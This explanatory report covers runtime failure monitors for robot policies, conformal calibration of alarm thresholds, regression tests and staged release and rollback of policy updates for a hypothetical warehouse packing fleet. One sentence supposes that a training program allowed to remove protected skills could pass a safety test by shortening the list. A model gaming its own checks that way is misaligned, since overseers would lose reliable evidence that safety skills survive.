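Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed FAIL-Detect for policies that learn from human demonstrations. It needs no examples of failure. Their most reliable score works as follows:

1. One network compresses the camera images, and the software combines the result with the robot's joint readings into a list of numbers.
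2. A second network, trained on successful demonstrations, learns to turn such lists into random noise of a standard size.
3. During a run, the software passes each new list through the second network. Familiar scenes come out as ordinary noise, and unfamiliar ones tend to come out as larger numbers. The sum of their squares is the score.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold for that moment of the task, the software raises an alarm.

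Calculating the score took about 0.04 seconds per step in one simulated task. Xu and colleagues noticed that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A score like that could miss the change from matt cardboard to glossy film.

### The policy's uncertainty and activations

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so an alarm for every new carton would be a nuisance. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore combine unfamiliarity with uncertainty in a monitor called FIPER. Many recent policies generate their actions partly at random, so one image can lead to several different plans. FIPER draws between 30 and 256 of them, depending on the task, and divides the space around the gripper into cells. If a share $p_c$ of the plans puts the gripper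 in cell $c$ at a given moment, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

If half the plans have the robot reach for a carton from the left and half from the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. Variance is a poor substitute because two equally good grasps on opposite sides of a carton have a high variance, even though the policy has only two clear options.

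FIPER adds up the entropy over the steps of each plan and over the most recent plans. It raises an alarm only if both this total and a separate score for unfamiliarity exceed their thresholds. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but a policy that makes a confident mistake in a familiar scene won't trigger an alarm.

*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network calculates on the way from images to actions. At each step, a small second network turns the last layer's activations into a score between 0 and 1, and the software adds up the scores over the run. The second network learns from successful and failed runs labelled only by outcome, and it adds less than a millisecond per step. In some simulated tests, activations from failed runs resembled each other even across different tasks, which suggests that one detector could work for many tasks.

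### Progress on the task

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two monitors side by side. One checks for erratic behaviour. The policy plans several steps ahead and replans before it finishes, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time, measures how much successive batches differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run.

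A robot that smoothly puts an object in the wrong place won't trigger this monitor, so the other monitor uses a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". It needs the video because, when given only single images, it classified every run of one simulated task as a failure. GPT-4o, the model used in most of these tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, long enough for a packing arm to finish two more picks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same division between erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

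### A drone's steering commands

MazraehKhatiri, whose University of Lugano dissertation also covers the Surrealist test generator, built a monitor called Superialist that needs no access to the policy. It reads only the headings that a drone's navigation software commands. The drone's only camera faces forward, so the drone has to turn to look around. When the software keeps changing its planned path, the commanded heading swings back and forth.

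Superialist cuts the headings into five-second windows that overlap by half. A network trained on normal flight compresses and then reconstructs each window, with larger errors for unusual patterns. The score is the average error over four successive windows, which span 12.5 seconds of flight. MazraehKhatiri set the threshold at 0.3 based on the distribution of errors in normal flights.

Three people labelled 731 simulated flights from two test sets. When Superialist, which monitors drones for hesitation, raised an alarm, they agreed that the drone was flying erratically in 90% of cases in the first set and 96% in the second. But only 43% of the alarms in the first set and 74% in the second came from flights they had labelled unsafe, because drones often hesitated and then found a safe path. In 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% in the second, the drone flew too close to an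 obstacle smoothly and without hesitating, so Superialist can't be expected to catch them.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, FIPER and *SAFE* all set their thresholds with some form of conformal calibration. Suppose the maker wants no more than a share $\delta$ of successful picks to trigger an alarm. It records $n$ successful picks, notes the highest score in each, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position

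$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 picks and $\delta = 5\%$, this is the 49th. If the next successful pick happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. The scores can follow any distribution.

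With ten picks and the same $\delta$, the formula gives the 11th of ten scores, which doesn't exist. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Sentinel's test on a real robot used ten successful runs and a 5% level, too few runs for the guarantee to hold at that level. Römer and colleagues also calibrated with ten runs on each of their real tasks.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so one threshold for the whole run can be too loose. Xu and colleagues vary the threshold over time. They compute the average score at each moment from one group of successful runs, measure how far a second group of successful runs differs from it, and set the threshold at the average plus a margin. They tested this with Sentinel's monitor of erratic behaviour on a simulated arm that puts a square nut on a peg. Alarms came after 119 steps on average, compared with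 352 for a single threshold. Successful runs took 151 steps, so the average alarm with a single threshold came long after a successful run would have ended.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it. Römer and colleagues note that a similar guarantee for catching failures would require examples of failures.

The false-alarm guarantee also applies to each run separately. The fleet makes about 456,000 successful picks a day, so a 5% rate could produce 22,800 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, people would spend 190 hours a day checking them. To guarantee no more than one false alarm per arm per day, the maker needs at least 9,119 successful picks for calibration. One arm makes that many in a day, so a fleet can collect enough data more easily than a laboratory can, provided that a person or an automatic check can tell which picks succeeded.

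### How many failures the monitors catch

| Monitor | Robot and tasks | Runs | Result | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* | Mobile robot pushing a chair | 20 real | 100% of failures caught, 10% false alarms | 9.6 s after the start |
| FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues | Two arms folding a towel or cleaning up a spill | 20 or 50 real per test | Balanced accuracy about 74% | Usually before a successful run would end |
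| FIPER, by Römer and colleagues | Three simulated tasks, two real ones | 1,500 simulated, 40 real | 91% caught, 35% false alarms | 30% of the way through the time allowed |
| *SAFE* | One arm, 13 tasks | 780 real, including training | ROC-AUC 87 on familiar tasks, 64 on new ones | Not reported for the real arm |
| Superialist, by MazraehKhatiri | Simulated drone avoiding obstacles | 731 simulated | 52% and 87% of unsafe flights caught, 10% false alarms | 42 to 50 s before coming within 1 m of an obstacle |

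Here the false-alarm rate is the share of successful or safe runs that trigger an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The 74% for FAIL-Detect somewhat overstates its performance because it uses whichever score worked best in each test. ROC-AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, and guessing again gives 50.

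Catching ten failures out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch all ten 5% of the time. Results also depend on who runs the test. In its original paper, Sentinel's monitor of erratic behaviour had a balanced accuracy of more than 90% on a simulated pushing task. Römer and colleagues tested it on recordings from the same study and got 71%, averaged over ten threshold levels.

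FIPER got its best result with a threshold that its proof doesn't cover. With one it does cover, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. That false alarm rate is still above the intended 1% to 10%, probably because about 1,100 of the 1,540 test runs used deliberately altered conditions. Römer and colleagues also chose the type of threshold and other settings by how well they worked on the same five tasks, so FIPER may do worse on new tasks.

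Failures were common in all these tests, but the packing arms fail in only 5% of picks. If FIPER performed as well in the warehouse as in its best result, the share of alarms that were genuine would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.91}{0.05 \times 0.91 + 0.95 \times 0.35} = 12\%$$

A monitor can also seem to predict failures when it only measures time. In some simulators, a successful run ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so run length alone would separate them perfectly. *SAFE* corrected for this by comparing simulated runs over equal lengths. In one simulated benchmark, it still flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. An alarm that early can reflect a difficult starting position, but not a mistake the robot hasn't made yet.

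### How an update breaks the calibration

Conformal calibration works only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new policy version can change the scores even if the arm packs just as well as before. Suppose that under version 20, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 10 for successful picks and 16 for failed ones. A threshold of 13.3 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Version 21 might shift all the scores up by 3 or down by 4:

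| Version | Average score, successes | Average score, failures | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 91% |
| 21, higher scores | 13 | 19 | 44% | 99.8% |
| 21, lower scores | 6 | 12 | 0.01% | 26% |

If the scores rise, each arm raises about 250 false alarms an hour, and someone will soon notice. If they fall, the monitor misses three-quarters of the failures, but having fewer alarms looks like an improvement, and the guarantee of at most 5% false alarms still holds. To detect this problem, the maker has to test the monitor on known failures, for example by giving one arm cartons that it can't grip.

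In both cases, the scores still separate successes from failures as well as before, so the maker only has to set the threshold again with picks from version 21. One arm can supply 50 successful picks in about five minutes. If the update changes what the score means, however, the maker has to retrain the monitor too. Monitors that use activations are probably the most vulnerable to this. *SAFE* tested two trained copies of one policy design, made for different robots, and had to train a separate detector for each because their activations differed. Some updates may disrupt monitors less. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers increasingly put changes into small, reversible modules and leave the main network unchanged. If a module doesn't alter the part that processes images, a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs should still give the same image the same score.

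None of the experiments in the table tested a monitor on a later version of the policy it was built for, or on the same robot over months. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept the policy and changed the surroundings. On the real arms, they started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula nearby, or used a green towel after the policy had trained with white and grey ones. With the old thresholds, most of their scores flagged too many runs, in some cases nearly all the successful ones. New thresholds, based on 17 to 20 successful runs in the changed conditions, generally worked better. But the old thresholds still worked well in simulation when they raised the camera by 10 cm. Some changes matter much more than others, so a maker can't assume that the old thresholds will work with a new version of the policy.

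A maker could settle the question for its own fleet in about six months. It would build a monitor for one version and leave it unchanged. Each month it would run the newest version for 4,000 picks on each of two arms, one with a new gearbox and one with a worn gearbox, without letting alarms interrupt the picks. At a 5% failure rate, each batch contains about 200 failures, enough to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 4 percentage points. The unchanged monitor, a copy with a new threshold and a fully retrained copy can all score the same picks. Testing six versions would take 40 hours on each arm. Running the original version again every month as well would add 33 hours per arm and show how much of any change came from wear or packaging.

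### Declines that no single run reveals

Sentinel, FIPER and the other monitors in the table add up scores within a single run, such as a pick or a flight, and reset before the next one, so they can't detect a slow decline in which every run looks normal.

Suppose a healthy arm takes 6.0 seconds per pick, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and a monitor flags any pick longer than 7.5 seconds. As the gearbox wears, the average rises by 0.02 seconds a week. After ten weeks it is 6.2 seconds, and the arm completes 19 fewer picks an hour, but 99.5% of its picks still pass. The daily average shows the slowdown after just one week, because with 9,600 picks a day, chance moves this average by only about 0.005 seconds.

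In practice, daily averages also vary with the cartons. A week of heavy orders could slow every arm by more than 0.02 seconds. The maker can remove much of this variation by comparing each arm with the other 49. If only arm 17 has slowed down, its gearbox, gripper or camera is the likely cause. If all fifty slowed down on the day of an update or a delivery of new film, the cause is probably something they share. This comparison can't detect wear that affects all the arms equally. To detect such wear, the maker can apply a cumulative-sum test to the results of regular test movements.

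The scores from single-run monitors may help too. Xu and colleagues found that successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slower or jerkier than usual and had higher scores. If the average score of arm 17's successful picks keeps rising from month to month, the arm may be nearing the limit of what its policy can handle, even though it hasn't started dropping cartons. To detect that rise, the maker has to keep one old version of the monitor unchanged. If it resets the threshold every month using picks from worn arms, what counts as normal will change as the arms wear.

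### What the robot should do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot has a safer option and enough time to use it. An arm moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 0.4 seconds to stop. Stopping is usually safe for an arm on a fixed base. But if the arm has trapped someone's hand against a shelf, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped, so the arm should back away. And if stopping cuts power to a gripper that opens without it, the gripper will drop its carton.

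For ordinary failures, the best response to an alarm depends on how much time it takes and how much it saves. If 12% of alarms are genuine and a dropped carton takes two minutes to clear up, a response that always prevents the drop saves an average of 14 seconds per alarm. Finishing the pick at half speed is worthwhile because it adds only about 6 seconds, but calling a person for 30 seconds is not. The maker could therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for asking for help. This reasoning doesn't suit injuries, and none of these learned monitors is reliable enough to replace the protective stop that operates when a person comes near.

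A drone can often hover while someone decides what to do. MazraehKhatiri suggests sending Superialist's warnings to both the flight controller and the pilot on the ground, who may be watching several drones at once. The pilot would often have time to react, because the drone was on average about 3.5 m from the nearest obstacle at the first warning.

Walking robots have much less time. In a simple model that treats a two-legged robot as a weight on a light leg, a robot with its centre of mass at height $h$, moving forward at speed $v$, can stop only by putting a foot down at a distance of

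$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

in front of its centre of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 m and a speed of 1 m/s, this is 30 cm. If the legs simply freeze, the robot falls forward. In the same model, an uncorrected lean triples every third of a second, so a vision-language model that takes 14 seconds to answer can't help.

The safe response is therefore another movement, in which the robot takes one or two more steps, stands still, and perhaps kneels if nobody is within reach. On stairs, it may be safer to continue to the landing. These movements need their own controller, which has to work without relying on whatever caused the alarm. If the alarm came from a blocked camera, the controller has to place the robot's feet using only the joint and force sensors. If it came from a weak knee motor, the robot may not be able to kneel.

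## Testing, releasing and reversing updates

A monitor can react to a bad version only after that version has started controlling the robot. Tests before release can stop it earlier if they check for lost skills as well as average performance.

### A higher average and a lost skill

Suppose the maker runs versions 20 and 21 of the packing policy on the same 1,000 test scenes. In ten scenes, a heavy carton has a torn base, and the robot should leave it and call a person.

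| Scene | Number | Version 20 correct | Version 21 correct | Newly correct | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt cardboard | 700 | 672 | 686 | 18 | 4 |
| Glossy film | 290 | 256 | 275 | 25 | 6 |
| Heavy carton, torn base | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 938 | 963 | 43 | 18 |

The average success rate rises from 93.8% in version 20 to 96.3% in version 21, but version 21 fails in 18 scenes that version 20 handled correctly. In eight of these, a heavy load could fall on someone's foot. A maker who keeps only the two averages can't count such regressions, because counting them requires each scene's result under both versions.

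Random samples of ordinary work would probably miss this loss. If one carton in 100,000 is heavy and torn, a sample of 1,000 picks has about a 1% chance of containing one. Losing the skill would lower average success by only 0.0008 percentage points, but the fleet would mishandle about 115 of these cartons a month.

Retraining can cause such a loss because it adjusts the network to reduce the average error over the training data. The network uses the same numbers in many situations, so an adjustment that helps with film can change what the arm does with a torn carton. The data include so few torn cartons that handling them worse hardly changes the average error. The maker therefore has to stage rare, dangerous situations and set a separate pass mark for them. If the arm responds correctly in ten out of ten trials, the maker can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 26%. Showing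 that it is below 5% with the same confidence takes 59 correct responses out of 59.

Retraining sometimes lowers the average too. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, researchers repeatedly retrained simulated policies for inserting a peg with two arms. They tested each new version and the current one over 30 fresh attempts each, and rejected the new version if its average reward, the simulator's score for progress on the task, was more than 10% lower. They rejected 22.5% of the new versions that they had not deliberately damaged, though some of these may have scored lower by chance, since 30 attempts is a small sample. The share was 0% in two of the four runs and 40% and 50% in the others, so a maker can't assume that a training program that has produced good updates will keep doing so. The researchers compared only overall performance, so the 22.5% doesn't count regressions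 the way the table does.

### Deciding between two versions with few trials

The maker can find out which version is better overall with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War for inspecting manufactured goods.

In a simple form of the test, the engineer runs both versions on each scene and ignores scenes where they get the same result. Every other scene is a win for one version, and the test stops when one of them is $k$ wins ahead. If the better version takes a share $p$ of the wins, the chance of choosing the wrong one is

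$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

Versions 20 and 21 get different results in 61 of the 1,000 scenes, and version 21 wins 43 of those, so $p$ is 0.70. If the test stops when one version leads by four wins, the chance of an error is 3%. The test takes nine differing scenes on average, which means running about 150 scenes. An engineer who fixed the number of scenes in advance would need about 310 for the same error rate.

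Successive monthly versions often perform more similarly than this. If a new version corrects 3% of scenes and breaks 2%, $p$ is 0.6. For a 4% chance of error, the engineer then needs a lead of eight wins, which takes about 740 scenes on average. Comparing the versions on separate random picks would take about 3,300 picks with each. The saving depends on rebuilding each scene almost exactly, which may take longer than the extra picks when the scene contains crumpled film.

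An engineer can't get the same saving by repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test. If two versions are equally good and the engineer checks ten times at equal intervals, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference rises from 5% to about 19%.

The sequential test compares averages, so version 21 would usually pass within 150 scenes. The torn cartons need their own test, which could also be short, because a version that mishandles eight in ten of them will probably fail on the first one staged.

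### A complete release procedure

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, combine such tests with later safeguards. They divide a robot's software into skills, such as grasping and placing, and treat each new version of a skill as a candidate that must pass four compatibility checks:

- **Interface.** The rest of the software must still be able to use the skill. The check compares inputs, outputs, dependencies and the conditions that must hold before and after the skill runs. A version that needs a second camera would fail on arms that have only one.
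- **Policy.** Here the word means the rules on what the robot may do, which must cover everything the new version can do. A version that requests direct control of the motors may go beyond them.
- **Behaviour.** Engineers compare six averages from recorded runs: success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. A version can fail this check even if it succeeds more often.
- **Recovery.** The software must still be able to detect the skill's failures, stop it safely and return to the previous version.

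An interface failure leads to rejection of the candidate update. A gap in the rules leads to rejection or human review. If the candidate behaves badly, it may only undergo further tests. If recovery is weak, it may run only with close monitoring and a rollback ready.

Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping skill that uses 40% more force and skips an alignment step. Each grasp stays below the force limit, so it passes a check on single actions. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped alignment step.

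The full procedure has seven stages:

1. Engineers register the candidate with its origin, permissions and dependencies. The robot can't use it yet.
2. Software runs the compatibility checks.
3. In a sandbox, an isolated simulation, the candidate performs normal tasks and then tasks with added noise, delays and tool failures.
4. In a shadow run, it receives the same live inputs as the current version but controls nothing.
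5. Gated activation puts it in control only if all the earlier results meet the limits for that workplace. Where people share the space, someone may also have to approve it.
6. Monitoring continues after activation and can lead to restrictions, human review or a rollback.
7. A rollback restores the previous version, and the record of the whole process remains for an audit.

### Six rounds of upgrades

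Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They compared three ways of handling candidates over six rounds of upgrades, with 15 random seeds. An activation is unsafe if the new version then behaves unsafely.

| Method | Task success, last round | Unsafe activations | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Unchecked upgrades | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
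| Checked upgrades | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The 60% is weak evidence about real updates because the researchers planted the faults. For each skill, 8 of the 14 candidates (57%) were faulty, so a robot that installs everything should do about this badly. The 60% appears to represent 9 of the 15 runs. Zero in 15 is a good result, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

A robot that never updates has no unsafe activations either, so the value of the procedure depends on how much improvement it allows. Success rose by only 1.9 percentage points with the procedure, compared with 7.4 for unchecked upgrades. The difference in success between checked and unchecked upgrades could be due to chance ($p = 0.094$), and the 1.9-point gain may be too.

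One reason for the small gain may be that the procedure rejected good candidates. In the first screening test, it accepted all 18 good candidates and blocked 18 of 24 faulty ones. In a later test under three sets of operating rules, it caught every faulty candidate but seems to have rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. The paper calls this figure a false-accept rate, but attributes it to stricter rules rejecting more candidates. Loosening the screening thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty candidates blocked from 75% to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

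The shadow run caught 40% of the regressions detected before activation. The sandbox had missed all of these, which included every case of unstable retrying. On a real arm, a shadow version might not reveal this fault, because it gets no result from its own first attempt and so has nothing to retry. Qin and colleagues say their shadow version ran in a parallel simulator, which could provide that result. A maker would need an accurate live simulation of each arm to do the same.

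After activation, the researchers added sensor noise, motor delays and unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.8% of these cases according to the paper's summary, or 79.6% according to its detailed results. About one rollback in five failed, even though the simulator could restore the scene instantly.

Qin and colleagues also estimated what would happen without each stage:

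| Stage removed | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 79.6% |
| Recovery check | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Shadow run | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Rollback | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Monitoring | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| Sandbox | 12.5% | 66.7% |

The recovery check has the smallest effect on unsafe activations, but leaving it out makes many later rollbacks fail. A maker who judged each stage only by the bad updates it stopped might therefore remove the recovery check by mistake. The researchers estimated most of these figures from recordings of the full procedure. When they reran two of the reduced versions, the results were within 2 percentage points of the estimates.

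All of this evidence comes from one simulated robot and three simple tasks. Planted faults are also easier to catch than natural ones when the same people design both the faults and the checks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a small trial on a real robot next.

### What the companion study adds

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, which shares four authors with Qin and colleagues' paper, examines the release gate and the rollback separately. In each of four runs, the researchers damaged three new versions by adding random noise to their networks. The paper compares three rules for releasing them.

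With no safeguard, the damaged versions reduced the reward by an average of 14.5%, usually for about one further round of training. A gate with the 10% limit stopped all 12. This was almost certain, because the researchers had made the damage large enough to lower the reward by at least 16% in the same kind of test. The third rule was to install every version and restore the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below its recent median. It caught 9 of the 12 and missed all 3 in one run, where the reward fell by 6% to 13%. In a separate test, noise no more than 40% as strong never triggered a rollback.

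As with gradual wear, the maker also has to compare each candidate with the version it first approved. If each of sixty monthly versions were 2% worse than the last, every one would pass a test that allows a 10% drop from the previous version, but the final one would perform at about 30% of the original level.

The researchers had also built a safety filter for the robot's actions. On five of six tasks it removed 98% to 100% of violations, but the robot never completed any of the six tasks with the filter on. The cause was a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. Whenever the arm came near it, the filter replaced the whole command with zeros. The original test counted violations but not completed tasks, so a filter that stopped the robot from working could still score well. A release gate can have the same fault, because a gate that rejects every update also blocks every bad one.

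### Why web-service practice transfers badly

Qin and colleagues borrowed much of their procedure from web services. A website operator can send 1% of visitors to a new version, compare error rates, and return everyone to the old version within seconds if something goes wrong. Most requests are independent, and the old version still works as well as it did before.

A robot has only one set of motors, so two versions can't control it at once. A shadow run has the same weakness as replay, because the new version sees only the results of the old version's actions. Suppose the new version steers the gripper 5 mm per second too far to the left. The real arm follows the old version, so every image shows the gripper in the right place and each new command looks nearly correct. If the new version controlled the arm, the gripper could be 10 mm off after a two-second reach, unless the new version corrected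 itself.

A shadow run is still useful for checking whether the new version crashes, responds in time on the arm's own computer, finds the carton, or issues a forbidden command. It also includes situations that testers didn't think of. The fleet makes 480,000 picks a day, so something that happens once in 100,000 picks would come up about five times a day.

A staged release can show how the world reacts to a new version while putting fewer people at risk. Suppose the version causes a dangerous failure every 500 arm-hours on average. If all fifty arms run it, the maker should expect 1.6 failures on the first day. With five arms, the maker would wait about six days on average to see one, and could then stop the release. The choice of arms matters, because the maker would learn little about the oldest arms by testing five recently serviced ones.

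The 45 arms that keep the old version are a useful comparison because they handle the same week's packaging. But arms in a warehouse affect each other more than visitors to a website do. If an updated arm builds awkward stacks that an arm with the old version has to unload, the old version's success rate may fall, making the new version look better by comparison.

Rollback is the hardest practice to transfer. An operator can redirect a web request, but a robot may be holding a carton by one corner when the alarm sounds. If the old policy takes over at that moment, it starts from a grasp it would never have produced. Before the switch, the arm should put the carton down and move to a known position, using a routine that doesn't depend on the failed version.

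The old version may also have become worse since the maker last used it. Suppose it still succeeds with 95% of matt cartons but only 70% of film-wrapped ones, and film now makes up 40% of the work. A rollback then gives

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%$$

even though the maker's records still show 95%. Wear can lower the figure further. The maker therefore has to keep testing the old version on current cartons and worn arms for as long as it may need to return to it.

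### Five layers of safety

Nguyen and colleagues organise the safeguards for an evolving humanoid into five layers, which would also suit the packing arms.

| Layer | Requirement | Difficulty in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Limited step size | Each update changes the robot only a little | Sixty small changes can add up to a large one |
| Verification in a model | The update passes in a simulator or world model | The model may describe a gearbox as it was a year ago |
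| No loss of protected skills | The robot keeps every skill on a safety list | Someone has to choose the skills and test each one |
| Alignment check | The update fits what the operator wants | The operator may want more speed than the people beside the arm do |
| Human control | People can pause and reverse the process | Fifty arms that learned separately would need 3,000 reviews in five years |

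The third layer, which no humanoid system known to Nguyen and colleagues explicitly enforces, would catch the loss of the torn-carton skill directly. Their mathematical goal for a lifetime of updates shows why it has to be a strict rule. It gives each period between updates a score:

$$U - aD - bR$$

Here $U$ is the robot's total performance in that period, $D$ is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify, $R$ is the penalty for losing old abilities, and $a$ and $b$ weight the two penalties. The goal is to maximize the expected total over all periods, with later periods counting for less. Because the formula adds everything together, a large enough gain in packing speed can outweigh a lost safety skill. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a separate condition that the robot must stay in a safe region after every update.

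Testing such a rule requires allowing for chance failures. Suppose the maker protects 20 skills, tests each one 59 times and rejects a version after a single failure. A version that responds correctly 99.9% of the time would still be rejected 69% of the time. If the maker instead runs 93 trials per skill and allows one failure in each skill, it keeps the same 95% confidence for each skill, and the same version passes 92% of the time. That takes 1,860 trials, or 31 hours at one minute each.

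The list of skills also has to change. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a robot in changing surroundings must forget some things in order to adapt. A grip learned for one type of carton may become useless, or even harmful, once the supplier replaces that carton. People should decide when to remove a skill, because a training program with that power could pass the test by shortening the list.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, current safeguards also largely fail to cover changes to the robot's body. Recalibrating a packing arm or replacing its gearbox can alter its movements even if the policy stays the same, so the maker should repeat the relevant tests after maintenance as well as after updates.

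### Removable modules and changes to the main network

The small, reversible modules that developers increasingly use can limit regressions. The packing arms could have a module for glossy film that switches on only when the camera detects film. With the module off, the main network would handle matt cardboard exactly as before. If the module worked badly with film, the maker could remove it without retraining anything.

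This advantage depends on how accurate the switch is. If the camera mistakes 1% of matt cartons for film and the module drops 30% of those, success with matt cardboard falls by up to 0.3 percentage points. Modules can also interfere with each other. Ten modules that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so the maker would probably test only the common ones. Changing the main network avoids the switches and may help with many tasks at once, but it may also change any part of the robot's behaviour.

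Handing control from one module to another can create new failures. In a test in *Evolving Skill Modules*, four separately trained policies took turns controlling the robot on a fixed schedule. The robot still held the correct position at the end of only 2.3% of the attempts that reached it, compared with 73.4% for a single policy with the same total amount of training. The handovers were largely responsible, since the robot held the position more often in every run when each policy's turn ended on a condition instead of at a fixed time. Each policy had learned the whole task, so the result is evidence against switching on a fixed schedule but doesn't show that dividing a task into skills is a mistake.

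Some modules are also easier to inspect than a network. *Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stores a robot's skills as instructions and short programs, which an engineer can compare line by line. One AI agent proposes a change, a second diagnoses the results using information from the simulator, and a third decides whether to accept the change after 25 validation runs, which also test for regressions. The robot succeeded at 56.3% of unfamiliar simulated tasks with this procedure, and at 43.0% without the third agent and its validation runs.

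Twenty-five runs would have a 93% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 10% of runs, but only a 40% chance of revealing one that occurs in 2%. He and colleagues also froze the skills before using them on a real robot arm, so they didn't test updates in service.

A robot's behaviour depends on both its readable library of skills and the large AI model that writes the final program for each task. With skills from the same training method, the success rate was 56.3% when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and 49.0% when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did. If a maker relied on an outside company's model, a change to that model could alter the robot's behaviour even if every stored skill stayed the same. The maker would have to record the model's version and test each new version like any other update.

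### Updates that a fleet shares

Qin and colleagues did not test their procedure on a fleet, where an update can affect machines differently depending on their condition. Suppose a new policy raises the success rate by 3 percentage points on 42 packing arms but lowers it by 15 points on the eight oldest. The fleet's average rises by 0.12 points, but the old arms drop far more cartons. The maker would need to compare results by gearbox age before releasing the update to every arm, and might have to keep the old version on those eight.

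Using one version on every arm is simpler, but a hidden fault can then stop the whole warehouse on the same day. Keeping a few arms on the previous version would preserve some capacity and allow the two versions to be compared over time, but the maker would have to test and support both.

If the arms learn separately and share what they learn, the maker also has to test the combined policy before approving it, even if all fifty arms get good results individually. Two arms might each learn a safe way round a post, one passing on the left and the other on the right. Averaging their movements would send the gripper into the post. Averaging their networks could have less obvious effects, because a weight in the same position may play a different role in each network.

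Sharing can also make a rollback incomplete. If a faulty version runs for two weeks, its recordings enter the data for the next policy, which may learn the same bad grasp even after the maker has restored the old software. The maker has to set aside those recordings, and any module or policy that the arms trained on them, until someone has reviewed them. To find them all, the maker needs to know which version each arm was running when it made each recording.

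## What records from deployed machines show

Most tests of release procedures use simulated robots and faults that researchers planted. Records from working machines describe faults that occurred in real use, but companies decide much of what becomes public. The most detailed records come from robotaxis, whose makers have to report crashes and safety defects to a regulator.

### Robots that learn from their own work

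One of the longest published records comes from Google's waste-sorting robots. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) describes how 23 mobile robots with arms sorted recyclables and trash in three office buildings. Over 24 months they collected 9,527 hours of experience, an average of 414 hours per robot, which is less than one packing arm works in a month. Google pooled the robots' data, added practice in simulation, and trained new policies centrally. The final tests covered 240 arrangements of waste, with 20 attempts at each, and measured the effects of design choices, extra data and unfamiliar objects. Because the tests compared policies, they contain little about how an individual robot aged. Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed the division that built the robots in early 2023.

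Physical Intelligence used a similar cycle to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The company deploys a policy, records its attempts and people's corrections, and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then retrains the policy to prefer those actions. As with the packing arms, the policy learns between periods of use. The company reports that this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Its longest reported run was 13 hours of making espresso, which is long enough to reveal a policy that gets stuck every hour but too short to reveal joint wear.

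Humanoid makers mostly publish totals. In November 2025, Figure AI reported that its robots had worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. The company also said the hardware failed most often at the forearm, which is useful evidence about wear. But it gave only totals for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether a later policy did better than an earlier one.

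Warehouse fleets are much larger. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had more than a million robots and that a new AI model for routing them would cut their travel time by 10%. The 10% figure also comes from the company, and it measures speed rather than safety. The 2026 training run with 96 robots is better documented, but it lasted less than seven hours.

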